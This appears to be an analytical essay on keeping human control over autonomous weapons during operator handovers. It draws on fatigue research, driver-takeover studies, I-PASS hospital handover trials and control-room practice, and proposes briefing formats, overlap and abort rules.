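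Displays of uncertainty are meant to counter automation bias. For example, the screen could show that a match is 70% likely instead of showing a solid box labelled "radar". This would help in the case of the weather radar if the software was unsure. It might not have helped with the Tornado, which met all of the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The display might have shown a strong match and reassured the crew, when they needed to know that the criteria were broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft. A list of other things that would produce the same match might have helped, but a crew with one minute has little time to read a list. Percentages also require an operator to decide what to do at 70%, and two operators on successive shifts may choose different thresholds.

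The interface can also explain why the software selected a target. It might highlight the part of the image that produced the match, or report that the signal fits the stored profile but the vehicle does not. Puscas considers such efforts important but warns that they make the interaction more complex, which can itself weaken human control. An explanation can also make an error more convincing. If the software has mistaken a weather radar for a target, highlighting the dish gives the operator another reason to agree. Explanations seem most useful during the search, when he has several minutes to compare them with what he sees. In the last seconds of an approach, they would mostly compete with the video for his attention.

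All these displays work only if the operator looks at them and thinks about what they mean. Puscas reports a British defence study's suggestion that the interface give him things to search for, such as particular objects or anomalies. Messages can also prompt him to check the system's status. Endsley told Puscas in an interview that operators need meaningful tasks. In the valley, asking the operator every ten minutes to find and mark any vehicle that has arrived would keep him looking at the ground and leave a record of what he saw, unlike asking him to press a button to prove he is awake. Even a useful task takes his eyes off something else, so the software should stop asking once the munition starts its approach.

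### Is "lost awareness" only another name for error?

Critics have long objected that the concept of situational awareness relabels mistakes after they have happened. An investigator learns that an operator shot down the wrong aircraft, finds a fact that should have stopped him, and concludes that he had lost awareness. This reasoning is circular, because the mistake is the only evidence for the loss of awareness that is supposed to explain it.

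The accidents in this field give the objection some force. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because, in its view, he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The decisive fact is much easier to pick out once you know that the missile on the screen was false. The Vincennes case shows how loosely people can apply such labels. Puscas attributes that disaster partly to too much trust in the ship's combat system, while Bode and Watts use it as an example of too little. The second reading fits the altitude evidence better, since the ship's own altitude data were correct. But neither label explains much without the details, since both can seem to fit the same crew.

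Endsley's method of measurement offers the best reply. The experimenter freezes the simulation before anyone has made the mistake and asks questions whose answers can be checked. Her definition also separates awareness from the decision, so a participant can score well and still decide badly. The results of Smith and colleagues add modest support, since brain and eye signals would be unlikely to predict the scores if the scores were only labels applied after errors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, three prominent automation researchers, also defended the concept in a 2008 article, describing it in the title as viable and empirically supported.

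This reply works for experiments but not for accident reports, because nobody froze the Patriot's screens in 2003 to ask the director which mode his batteries were in. An investigator can still avoid circular reasoning by naming the particular fact that someone lacked and checking it against messages, logs and interviews. If the director did not know that a ready launcher would fire, the Army can change the display or the wording of the order. If he knew and forgot, a change to his training or workload might do more good. A finding that he had "lost situational awareness" covers both cases, so it does not help anyone choose between these changes.

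## Whether and when to change operators

A commander who suspects that an operator has lost track of what is happening in the valley can replace him, but the replacement will know less about the engagement than the first operator. The commander has to weigh the risk that a tired operator will miss a reason to abort against the risk that a new one will miss it because she has only just arrived.

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the engagement remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reason to abort is equally likely to arise in any minute. The tired operator would miss it 30% of the time. A rested operator would miss it 60% of the time in her first ten minutes and 10% of the time after that. If H minutes remain, changing operators is safer when

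(0.6 × 10) + 0.1 × (H − 10) < 0.3 × H,

which works out to H > 25. With 20 minutes left, the tired operator should stay.

The break-even point moves if the handover permanently loses some knowledge. An operator who is never told about the clinic still won't know about it ten minutes later. If she keeps missing 20% of the reasons to abort, a change is worthwhile only with more than 40 minutes left. The danger also varies over time. In the valley, a missed ambulance matters most during the approach, so a change is worse than the formula implies just before the munition selects a target, and better than it implies an hour earlier.

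### The case for keeping the same operator

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage a failing autonomous weapon can do depends partly on how long a person takes to correct it. Some of the delay comes from the communications link, and some from the time the person needs to notice that something is wrong. A new operator will probably take longer to notice.

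*Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) reviewed the reasons for and against changing drone operators. Tvaryanas, a US Air Force medical officer, called these changes a critical part of the flight with a potentially high workload, and noted that they had played a part in several accidents. He expected a temporary loss of awareness after each change, but he inferred this from other kinds of work, such as air traffic control, because he found no study that had tested it on drone crews.

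### How attention fades

The main argument for changing operators is that people are bad at watching for rare events. According to the research Tvaryanas reviewed, they start to miss more signals, or respond more slowly, as early as 20 to 35 minutes into a task. In one study the decline began within 2 to 3 minutes, and responses eventually levelled off at 70% to 80% of their initial rate. In two studies of simulated air traffic control, people became slower over two hours at noticing aircraft on conflicting paths, and missed more of them.

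An operator with several munitions has a more varied job than this. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) makes this point about people who operate several drones and must keep switching between subtasks. The operator in the valley, with one munition and little to do, is more like the people in the laboratory.

The best field evidence comes from crews of the Predator, an armed American drone. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at a Nevada air base supporting the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Their mood, alertness, thinking and piloting got worse over a shift, whichever shift they worked. Nearly 55% potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder. Tvaryanas, who also worked on the study, reports that Predator operators' reaction times rose by 7.1% to 17.8% over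 an eight-hour shift, and that 92% of the operators described moderate to total boredom.

Slower reactions alone would not justify a handover. If an alert operator needs 5 seconds to react to a truck near the target, a 17.8% slowdown adds 0.9 seconds, far less than a new operator needs to understand the situation. The lapses of attention that accompanied the slowdown are a better reason, since an operator who is not looking may take a minute to notice the truck.

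Not every experiment found a decline. In *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, four two-person crews each completed three simulated missions of 8 to 10 hours. Their performance did not fall over a mission or from one day to the next, although the data suggested possible problems at night. Eight people are too few to rule out a moderate decline. Thompson and colleagues cite Army research in which crews reacted more slowly and recognised targets less well on long night flights, but not on three-hour flights.

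Tvaryanas suggests changing drone operators after 6 to 10 hours. He also cites a recommendation to keep continuous vigilance tasks under four hours. Much shorter turns might limit the decline in vigilance that starts after 20 to 35 minutes, but changing every half hour would mean 11 handovers in a six-hour engagement. If each caveat has a 90% chance of being passed on at each handover, as in the earlier calculation, its chance of being passed on at all 11 is about 31%. With a single change after three hours, the chance is 90%. Two operators who alternate would probably do better than a series of newcomers, because each remembers their own earlier turns.

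The replacement also has to be rested. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) surveyed Predator crews again after the Air Force had modified some shift schedules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*, fatigue was essentially unchanged, and nearly half of the crew members were sleepy enough to put their performance and safety at risk. The researchers pointed to understaffing as the deeper problem. An understaffed unit could take on the risk of a handover and end up with another tired operator.

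### When the link or the operator's skill is the problem

A failing link can justify changing operators even when the current one is alert. Tvaryanas reports that with delays of more than one second, operators lose the real-time feedback they need to steer by hand. People also get worse at detecting and tracking targets when the picture updates less than twice a second or arrives more than two seconds late. A munition moving at 60 metres per second flies 120 metres in two seconds. A closer station may have a better picture, and Tvaryanas considers handing over to it especially useful when a strike could hit friendly forces. The change is best made while the old link still works, so that the outgoing and incoming operators can compare what they see.

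A lack of skill is a weaker reason to transfer control. If the operator cannot interpret a radar signal, a specialist can look at it and advise him without taking over the munition. The operator, who knows about the clinic, can still abort. A transfer makes more sense when the specialist has to steer the munition or adjust its sensor, because passing every correction through the operator would take too long.

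### Is there enough time?

A handover leaves the incoming operator able to make an informed decision only if

briefing + rebuilding awareness + deciding + sending the command < time left before the last abort point.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the briefing takes 60 seconds and the incoming operator needs 90 seconds to study the screen, 20 to decide and 5 to select the munition and send the command. The total is

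60 + 90 + 20 + 5 = 175 seconds.

With 240 seconds left, she has 65 seconds to spare, but with only 150 left, the handover would take 25 seconds too long. The 5 seconds cover only her own actions, because the last abort point already allows time for the command to reach the munition and for the munition to turn away.

A margin based on averages can mislead. Suppose three out of four operators rebuild awareness in 60 seconds and the fourth takes 180. The average is still 90 seconds, but the slow operator needs 265 seconds in total and misses even the 240-second limit. The other three need 145 seconds, so they would just meet a 150-second limit. A commander who knows only the average would approve a handover with a 240-second limit, though it fails one time in four, and refuse one with a 150-second limit, though it usually works.

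An incoming operator can abort the attack before all this is done, because sending a stop command takes about 5 seconds and requires almost no understanding of the situation. If only 150 seconds remain, the outgoing operator should normally keep control until the munition strikes or breaks off. If he has collapsed, his replacement should stop the attack, provided that stopping is safe, and then work out what was happening.

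During the search, nobody knows how much time is left to abort an attack. If the munition could find a radar and hit it in as little as 40 seconds, and the last abort point comes 4 seconds before impact, an operator can count on only 36 seconds. A handover that takes longer than that fails the timing test during a quiet search, just as it would at the start of an approach. A quiet period still gives the two operators time to talk, but the outgoing operator has to keep control until the new one is ready, or someone has to stop the munition from attacking in the meantime. If the munition waits for approval before each strike, the new operator can take as long as she needs, although the target may leave.

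### Hands on the wheel before understanding

The 90 seconds allowed for rebuilding awareness are a guess, and they make up more than half of the 175 seconds. The closest large body of evidence on how long it takes comes from drivers taking over from automated cars, who can operate the controls well before they understand the traffic.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study in which drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after a warning, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. To find out how long understanding takes, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement of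 the cars improved little with clips longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers need to know the speeds to predict where the cars will go, so the ability to anticipate probably comes back last.

Drivers also need time to spot dangers that have not fully appeared. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, they needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving throughout.

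Drivers took longer still to regain smooth control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a simulator that returned control either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away for at least 10 seconds. Under both arrangements, the drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. They steered more steadily when control returned at a predictable time, which modestly supports scheduling handovers.

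Most published takeover times measure only how long the driver took to make a first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 such times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button, but not what the drivers had understood. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) put the overall average at 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual cases from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The drivers with the longest average had a 60-second countdown, so many of them may have been in no hurry.

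Individual drivers vary just as widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the car until it prompted them to take control. With no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to look at the whole range. Liang and colleagues similarly propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer, but they warn against too much notice, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

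People taking over control can also understand the situation quickly. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, 20 simulator users understood the scene and started braking before a 4.5-second transition had finished. However, they faced an obvious danger, a car in front of them, while an incoming weapon operator may first have to discover that there is a danger.

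These times cannot simply replace the 90 seconds in the example. A driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road, while a weapon operator may need to know about a stretcher that disappeared indoors half an hour ago. The driver has also spent years learning how traffic behaves, gets immediate feedback when she turns the wheel, and can slow down to give herself time. However, the weapon operator can usually study the screen before she takes control. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) proposes that cars tell drivers where relevant objects are and how they are behaving, and an outgoing operator can already tell her replacement the same things. The driving studies support allowing extra time after someone reaches the controls, but they do not show how much a weapon operator needs.

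### Four policies

A force could forbid handovers after a set point, allow them only while the weapon is on hold or has withdrawn, require an overlap in which both operators follow the engagement, or have the weapon abort if nobody confirms control. These rules work very differently for a slow munition, a fast air-defence engagement and a link that suddenly fails.

| Policy | Slow loitering munition | Fast air defence | Sudden link loss |
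|---|---|---|---|
| No handover after a set point | Keeps the informed operator through the approach | Suits one attack, but may keep a tired operator on duty through many | Cannot prevent the change |
| Handover only with the weapon held or withdrawn | Costs fuel and perhaps the target | Leaves a gap in the defence | Works only if the weapon holds by itself |
| Handover with overlap | Works well if a second operator is available | Keeps the defence running | The outgoing operator's picture is already old |
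| Automatic abort if nobody confirms control | Usually costs only a missed target | May let a missile through | Works if the weapon can still turn away |

A sensible rule for the munition is to bar operator changes once it selects a target. The operator who watched the search then stays until the munition strikes or breaks off, which adds only a few minutes to his shift. In air defence, the same rule might start with the first alarm. If missiles keep arriving for six hours, the rule would keep an exhausted operator at his console, so it should allow changes whenever there is a lull.

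In the example, a 175-second hold makes the munition circle for another 10.5 kilometres. That is a small part of a flight lasting hours, but a mobile radar could move away in that time. The hold has to block new attacks as well as the current one, since some stop commands only send the munition back to searching. A ship cannot safely put its defensive system on hold for that long, because a whole missile attack could begin and end in that time. Another ship might defend it during the hold, if one is nearby.

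Overlap solves this problem for a planned change. The outgoing operator keeps control during the briefing and while his replacement studies the screen, so someone who understands the situation can act throughout those 150 seconds. If a missile appears halfway through, the outgoing operator deals with it and they restart the briefing later. Each change therefore requires two operators for several minutes, and an understaffed unit may struggle to provide the second.

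A sudden link loss can defeat all three of these rules. Suppose jamming cuts off the battalion's station and a station on the ridge regains contact with the munition 40 seconds later. The munition may have selected and struck a radar in the meantime. An automatic abort could prevent that if its timer runs out before the last abort point. If that point is 36 seconds away when the link is lost, a 30-second timer would work, but a 60-second timer would be too late. The 30-second timer would also let the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link for half a minute.

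Pressing a button to confirm control does not show that an operator is ready. The driving studies suggest that she could press it within a couple of seconds and still be far from understanding the scene. The automatic abort only covers the case where no one takes control, so a force would still need overlap or a hold to guard against an operator who doesn't yet understand the scene.

Aborting can itself endanger people. If the helicopters have already entered the valley, sparing the radar lets it guide missiles at them. The abort should immediately alert the commander, so that the helicopters can turn back if there is time. If the munition is nearly out of fuel and its only landing area lies beyond a village, breaking off could also be more dangerous than continuing towards a radar in an empty field, so the crew needs to choose a safer landing area before launch.

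The conflict is sharpest for a ship under attack. When nobody has confirmed control, a missile could kill much of the crew if the system stops firing, but the system could shoot down an airliner if it continues. One compromise would let it keep firing only at objects too fast to be airliners. It could then still fire at a missile flying at 900 metres per second, but it might not fire at one flying at 300, which is only a little faster than a cruising airliner. It might also fire at a friendly fighter, which can be as fast as many missiles. The right default also depends on who is flying nearby, so the commander should set it before the watch begins and review it when civilian or friendly aircraft enter the area.

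## Briefings, overlap and records that make a handover safer

A safe default limits the damage when nobody has taken control. When the change of operator is planned, the outgoing operator also has time to brief the incoming one. The strongest evidence on how to do this comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change.

### The I-PASS study

I-PASS is a fixed order for briefing the next doctor. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The American paediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues tested I-PASS at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train children's doctors, and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

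The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted again in the same six months of the next year. Besides a list of headings, the doctors got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, and feedback from senior doctors who watched their handovers. To find errors, a nurse at each hospital went through medical records and incident reports five days a week. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had done harm.

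| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so something else could have caused the improvement. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes this less likely, because healthier patients or laxer reporting would probably have reduced it too.

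Results varied widely between hospitals. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could be chance. Briefings had improved at all nine, so a better briefing did not reliably lead to fewer errors. At one hospital the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital, the overall fall would be about 17% instead of 23%. Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to none, and such a complete drop may partly reflect a change in how people recorded them.

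The doctors received everything at once, so the study cannot show which part worked. If a force printed the five headings on a card but skipped the workshops and feedback, it would be using something Starmer's team did not test.

### Later hospital trials

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up at 32 hospitals that included community hospitals and doctors who treat adults. Serious harm from bad handovers fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year. The share of observed handovers in which the incoming doctor gave a very good summary of what she had heard rose from 31% to 83%.

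The figures on harm are weaker evidence than those from the first study, because they come from surveys of the doctors who had just learned the method. The response rate was 58.6%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). The hospitals had applied to take part, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in handovers. The company did not exist when they designed the study, and statisticians with no ties to it analysed the data.

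Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found two such trials of I-PASS, both in intensive care, and neither showed a significant effect on patient outcomes. Many of those outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay, depend on so much else that a better briefing might barely change them. The same problem appears in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), where written briefings were still better 18 months after the change but readmissions had not changed significantly. A force that counted only wrong strikes would probably also struggle to tell whether its briefings had improved. It could instead plant facts in a simulated engagement and count how many the incoming operator knows.

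AHRQ describes a trial in seven German intensive care wards where doctors used a tablet with a handover checklist that ended with read-back and risks. In other periods they used the same tablet with a checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance, which separated the effect of the questions from the effect of having a new device. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly, but patients' organs were in better condition in the first 24 hours when doctors used the handover checklist. The doctors had received only brief instructions, so the trial tested something closer to handing out a card than to the full I-PASS programme.

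AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors as moderate, though it notes that nearly all the evidence comes from the method's developers. It raised the rating from low partly because similar methods had worked in fields such as aviation. Citing both this rating and aviation's experience in favour of standard briefings therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

Air traffic controllers use relief checklists for the same purpose. The list prompts the outgoing controller to mention a closed runway even if he has stopped thinking about it. If he forgets to mention that an aircraft has a problem, its pilot may call to report it, but a munition has nobody on board to correct the briefing.

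*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, helps in judging how far the hospital results apply to weapons. It uses a list of six things that human control of an AI system depends on, including understanding the situation, understanding the system, having time to decide and being able to change what the system does. A briefing mainly improves the two kinds of understanding. It uses up time and can't repair a broken link, so the hospital results apply best to a munition that is still searching, with a working link and several minutes to spare.

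### What people do in control rooms

A control room resembles a weapon operator's station more than a hospital ward does. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, reanalysed observations from space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19 in at least one of these places. They did not find read-back or a fixed order of topics, both of which are central to I-PASS.

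They did not test which strategies worked, so this does not show that read-back is useless. But people in dangerous jobs evidently relied on other methods, above all talking face to face and asking questions. In 16 handovers at mission control, 8 of 75 questions were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?" In the valley, that question might get the outgoing operator to admit that the radar he identified as air defence could be a weather radar.

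In all four settings, the incoming person looked at the displays before or during the briefing. Looking first seems better for a weapon operator. If she studies the radar before anyone tells her what it shows, she can form her own opinion and then compare it with the outgoing operator's. It also shortens the briefing, because he can skip what she has already seen. The ambulance dispatchers mentioned ambulances that the map showed in the wrong place, or one with a broken stretcher, but did not usually read out positions that were on the map.

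Mission controllers also explained their team's position on decisions that might be reopened. One thought a leaking power unit should stay off during the shuttle's return, and his briefing prepared his replacement to defend that view if others questioned it. An outgoing weapon operator could explain why he has refused to attack the northern radar, in case the commander asks again at 18:20.

Patterson and colleagues also cite a 1995 case in Tampa, Florida, in which a surgeon amputated the wrong leg. One contributing factor was that a nurse did not mention at handover that a clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation. Read-back could not have caught this omission, because the next nurse can't repeat something she never heard, but a standard question about known errors in the records might have.

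The earlier calculation, in which all ten caveats survived a handover only 35% of the time, shows why a briefing needs both read-back and a fixed order. Suppose half the losses happen because the outgoing operator forgets to mention a caveat, and half because the incoming operator mishears or forgets it. Perfect read-back removes only the incoming operator's half. This raises each caveat's chance of surviving from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all ten survive to about 60%. A fixed order addresses the other half, because the outgoing operator is prompted for his doubts whether or not he remembers having any.

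### Overlap and the moment of transfer

At mission control, the outgoing and incoming controllers worked side by side for an hour so the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings. In the other three settings, people sometimes stayed on when the situation was unusual or a colleague was still learning. Overlap lets the outgoing person catch errors that a briefing misses, because some misunderstandings show up only when the new person acts on them. If the incoming operator in the valley starts to send the munition towards the clinic, her predecessor can immediately tell her what the building is.

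While the outgoing and incoming operators overlap, both may watch half-heartedly, or both may give orders. AHRQ's *Tool*, a page of training material on hospital handovers, names uncertainty about who is responsible, or exactly when authority passes, as a major contributor to medical errors. In the control rooms, people marked the moment by taking over the seat or the headphones. One ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in your headphones before your colleague has handed over. Operators at two different stations can't mark the moment by changing seats, so they need to say aloud that control has passed. Both screens should also show who has control, in case anyone missed the conversation.

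Everyone in the four settings finished short tasks before handing over. In one exceptional case, mission control staff delayed a handover for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit. A weapon operator who has just started investigating a strange signal has a similar reason to stay, if he is still alert.

The ambulance centre's dispatchers also changed shifts ten minutes before the ambulance crews did, which would be easy to copy. If the operator, the commander and the soldiers at the checkpoint all change at 18:00, there may be nobody on duty who remembers why the commander set a limit. Staggering the changes keeps at least one of them in place while the operators brief each other.

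### Logs, replay and highlighted changes

Sometimes the outgoing operator can't give a briefing, and even when he can, he may misremember the times. An event log helps with both problems. Stumborg and colleagues want autonomous systems to record their inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes, but mainly for analysis after an operation, when an investigator has weeks to read the log. An incoming operator might have one minute to read it, and with one entry a minute, three hours over the valley would produce 180 lines.

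A button could let the operator record the targets he silently rejects, with a reason such as "looks like a weather radar". Patterson and colleagues found that control room staff already did something like this on paper. They used forms to scribble notes that were too minor for the official record but helped the next person carry on. Operators may be less frank if they expect their notes to be used later as evidence against them.

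Replay lets the new operator see what happened instead of reading about it. The last 40 minutes take four minutes to watch at ten times normal speed, and 40 seconds at 60 times. But at 60 times, a ten-second scene of two people carrying a stretcher indoors would last only a sixth of a second. Replay therefore works best when she has already learned from a log or a colleague where to look.

Software can also list or highlight what has changed. For the valley, it might report that a van arrived at 17:30 and that the northern radar has turned its dish. Mission control had automated logs of changes in sensor data, but Patterson and colleagues warned that these could not pick out significant changes or unexpected events. They recommended using such logs only to supplement a conversation between people. Image software has improved enormously since 2004, but it still can't tell from pictures alone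 that an ambulance's departure matters because the commander was waiting for it.

Interruption-recovery tools for drone supervisors also use replay and highlighted changes to help someone who has looked away. That person remembers the scene from before the interruption and only has to learn what has changed since. An incoming operator has no such memory, so a tool that works well after an interruption may work less well after a handover.

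### Summaries written by a language model

A language model could summarize three hours of log entries in a paragraph within seconds, but it could also add false details or leave something out. The outgoing operator will probably notice a false detail, such as a truck he never saw, but is less likely to notice an omission because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Suppose the log shows that the operator twice rejected the match with the northern radar because it looked like a weather radar. A model might summarise this as "The munition identified an air-defence radar in the north, and the operator deferred the attack." This is close to the truth, but "identified" makes the match sound certain, and "deferred" suggests that he was waiting for a better moment. On a form, an empty box headed "Doubts" would have warned the new operator that something might be missing, but a fluent paragraph gives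 no such warning.

The hospital trials of I-PASS did not test this kind of summary. The nearest evidence is on electronic forms. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised the share of trainees who followed the handover procedure from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Those gains came with a set structure, which a free paragraph lacks. AHRQ's review, whose search ran to mid-2024, lists AI among the subjects for future research.

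Using a model to write the summary may also save less time than expected. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to write a summary by hand. A model can write it in ten seconds, but the operator then needs three minutes to check it against the log, which leaves a saving of 50 seconds. Skipping the check would save him nearly four minutes, so the busiest operators have the strongest reason to skip it.

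A safer design would keep the fixed headings, copy the operator's doubts word for word and link each statement to its log entry. The model could also write questions for the outgoing operator, such as why he stopped the munition at 17:12, and leave him to answer them. Anyone testing such a tool should count omissions and invented details separately, because a summary that leaves out the clinic could still get a high overall quality score.

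### A model briefing

The briefing below is an example for the munition over the valley, and no force is known to use this briefing. It assumes that the incoming operator has already looked at the screen.

| Line | What the operators say | Loss it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State | "Munition two is searching the north of the valley with 70 minutes of fuel. It attacks unless we stop it. If it passes the ridge, it starts on a second area." | A wrong assumption about the mode, or a stored instruction she never gave |
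| 2. Target and confidence | "No target selected now. The software has matched the northern radar twice. I'd say it's even odds that it's air defence." | A possible target that becomes a certain one |
| 3. Doubts | "I stopped it both times because the dish looks like a weather radar's. At 17:30 two people carried a stretcher into the house next to it." | Rejected matches, and events no longer on the screen |
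| 4. Limits and when they lapse | "Permission ends at 19:00, when an aid convoy starts using the road. The limit is two civilians within 100 metres. I counted one outdoors at 17:52, so that needs redoing." | A deadline without its reason, or an old count that looks new |
| 5. Last abort point | "The last abort point is four seconds before impact. That could be 36 seconds after it selects something." | A belief that she will have minutes to decide |
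| 6. Stop conditions | "Stop it if the helicopters turn back or anyone goes near that house. The stop command only sends it back to searching, so it may try again." | His intentions, and what the command does |
| 7. Read-back | She repeats the doubts, limits and stop conditions in her own words, then asks what he is least sure of. | Words they understand differently |
| 8. Transfer | She tests the link and says, "I have control of munition two." He confirms it and stops sending commands. | A period with nobody in control, or with two people |

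The outgoing operator's six lines are about 150 words and take roughly a minute to say. If time is short, he can drop the first two, since most of their content is on the screen. The doubts and the stop conditions exist mainly in his head, so he should say those even if he has only 20 seconds.

The briefing would omit anything the outgoing operator hadn't noticed, such as a truck that arrived behind the house. The second line is also less precise than it sounds, because one operator may say "even odds" about a radar that another would call a probable target. The briefing covers only one munition, and an operator handing over seven would need about seven minutes at this pace. He would have to group the ones with identical settings and spend his time on the exceptions.

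### Practising together

Operators who have trained together are more likely to mean the same thing by terms such as "even odds" or "ours". Joint training is most useful for people who rarely meet, such as a launch crew and the mission crew that takes over from it. In the I-PASS programme, doctors practised handovers in role play and then got feedback from someone who had watched them at work. A weapons unit could do the same in a simulator. The instructor could give the outgoing operator ten facts, let him brief his replacement, then freeze the simulation and ask the replacement about them. If three crews in a row fail to pass on the same fact, such as the presence of a clinic, the problem is probably in the briefing format.

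The simulator should also include handovers that ought not to happen. A trainee who has only practised smooth transfers may feel obliged to accept a handover she should refuse, such as one offered just after the munition has begun its approach.

### Ritual and lack of time

The main objection is that checklists become rote. After 200 quiet shifts, an operator may recite the eight lines without thinking, and his replacement may repeat them just as automatically. The hospital research supports this worry. AHRQ cites a review of 28 studies of SBAR, another briefing format, whose headings are situation, background, assessment and recommendation. After training, people followed the format much more closely in classroom tests, but the improvement with real patients was small to moderate.

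I-PASS did better. In the 32-hospital project, the share of spoken handovers that consistently covered all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, but about a third still fell short after months of coaching. Senior doctors were watching those handovers, and unobserved ones may have been worse. However, the 18-month results from Stenquist and colleagues show that the gains can last.

A briefing done as a formality could be worse than an obviously poor one, because it leaves a record that everything was in order. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what the system does. An operator who has recited the limits without absorbing them is close to having only nominal control.

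A briefing is harder to recite from habit if it includes questions whose answers change each day, such as "What are you least sure of?", and if the listener objects when the answer never changes. Afterward, a supervisor could also ask the incoming operator for two randomly chosen facts from the briefing. This takes about 20 seconds and, unlike a ticked box, checks whether the operator understood.

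The other half of the objection is that an engagement leaves no time for any of this. In the nine-hospital study, a spoken handover took 2.4 minutes per patient before I-PASS and 2.5 afterwards, and AHRQ found that other studies also measured little or no difference. These figures show that an organised briefing takes about as long as a disorganised one, but not that a crew under attack has time for either. According to Cummings and colleagues, Patriot operators in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the system's decision to fire. The model briefing takes four times as long and couldn't be shortened enough to fit.

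The briefing therefore has to come before the emergency. Mission control gave a 15-minute update every day to people on call who might have to take over at short notice. A battalion could brief a reserve operator at another post when it launches the munition, and update her every half hour during the search. If a shell then hits the control post, she will already know about the clinic when she takes over, and her information will be at most 30 minutes old.

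## Who is responsible before, during and after a handover

Suppose a shell hits the control post at 18:20 and a reserve operator takes over the munition. Five minutes later the munition strikes the northern radar, which turns out to be a weather radar, and the blast kills two patients in the house next door. Investigators can use the log to establish who had control at the moment of the strike, but not who was responsible, because legal duty, command authority and moral blame can fall on different people.

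### Duty, authority and blame

A roster can set the minute when command authority moves from one operator to the other. Legal duties come from the law, so an operator can't end them by logging off. Moral blame depends on what someone knew or should have found out, and on what they could have done about it.

In the 18:00 shift change described earlier, these came apart within minutes.

| Time | Whose commands the munition accepts | Who has authority | Who knows about the radar beside the clinic |
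|---|---|---|---|
| 17:57 | Outgoing operator's | Outgoing operator | Outgoing operator |
| 17:59 | Incoming operator's | Outgoing operator | Outgoing operator |
| 18:03 | Incoming operator's | Incoming operator | Outgoing operator |
| 18:11 | Incoming operator's | Incoming operator | Both |

If the munition had hit that radar at 18:08, the incoming operator would have had the link and the authority, but nobody had told her about the clinic. The outgoing operator had sat beside her until 18:05 and could have told her at any time. An investigator who went by the roster would hold her responsible, but most people would blame him more, even though his authority had ended eight minutes before the strike.

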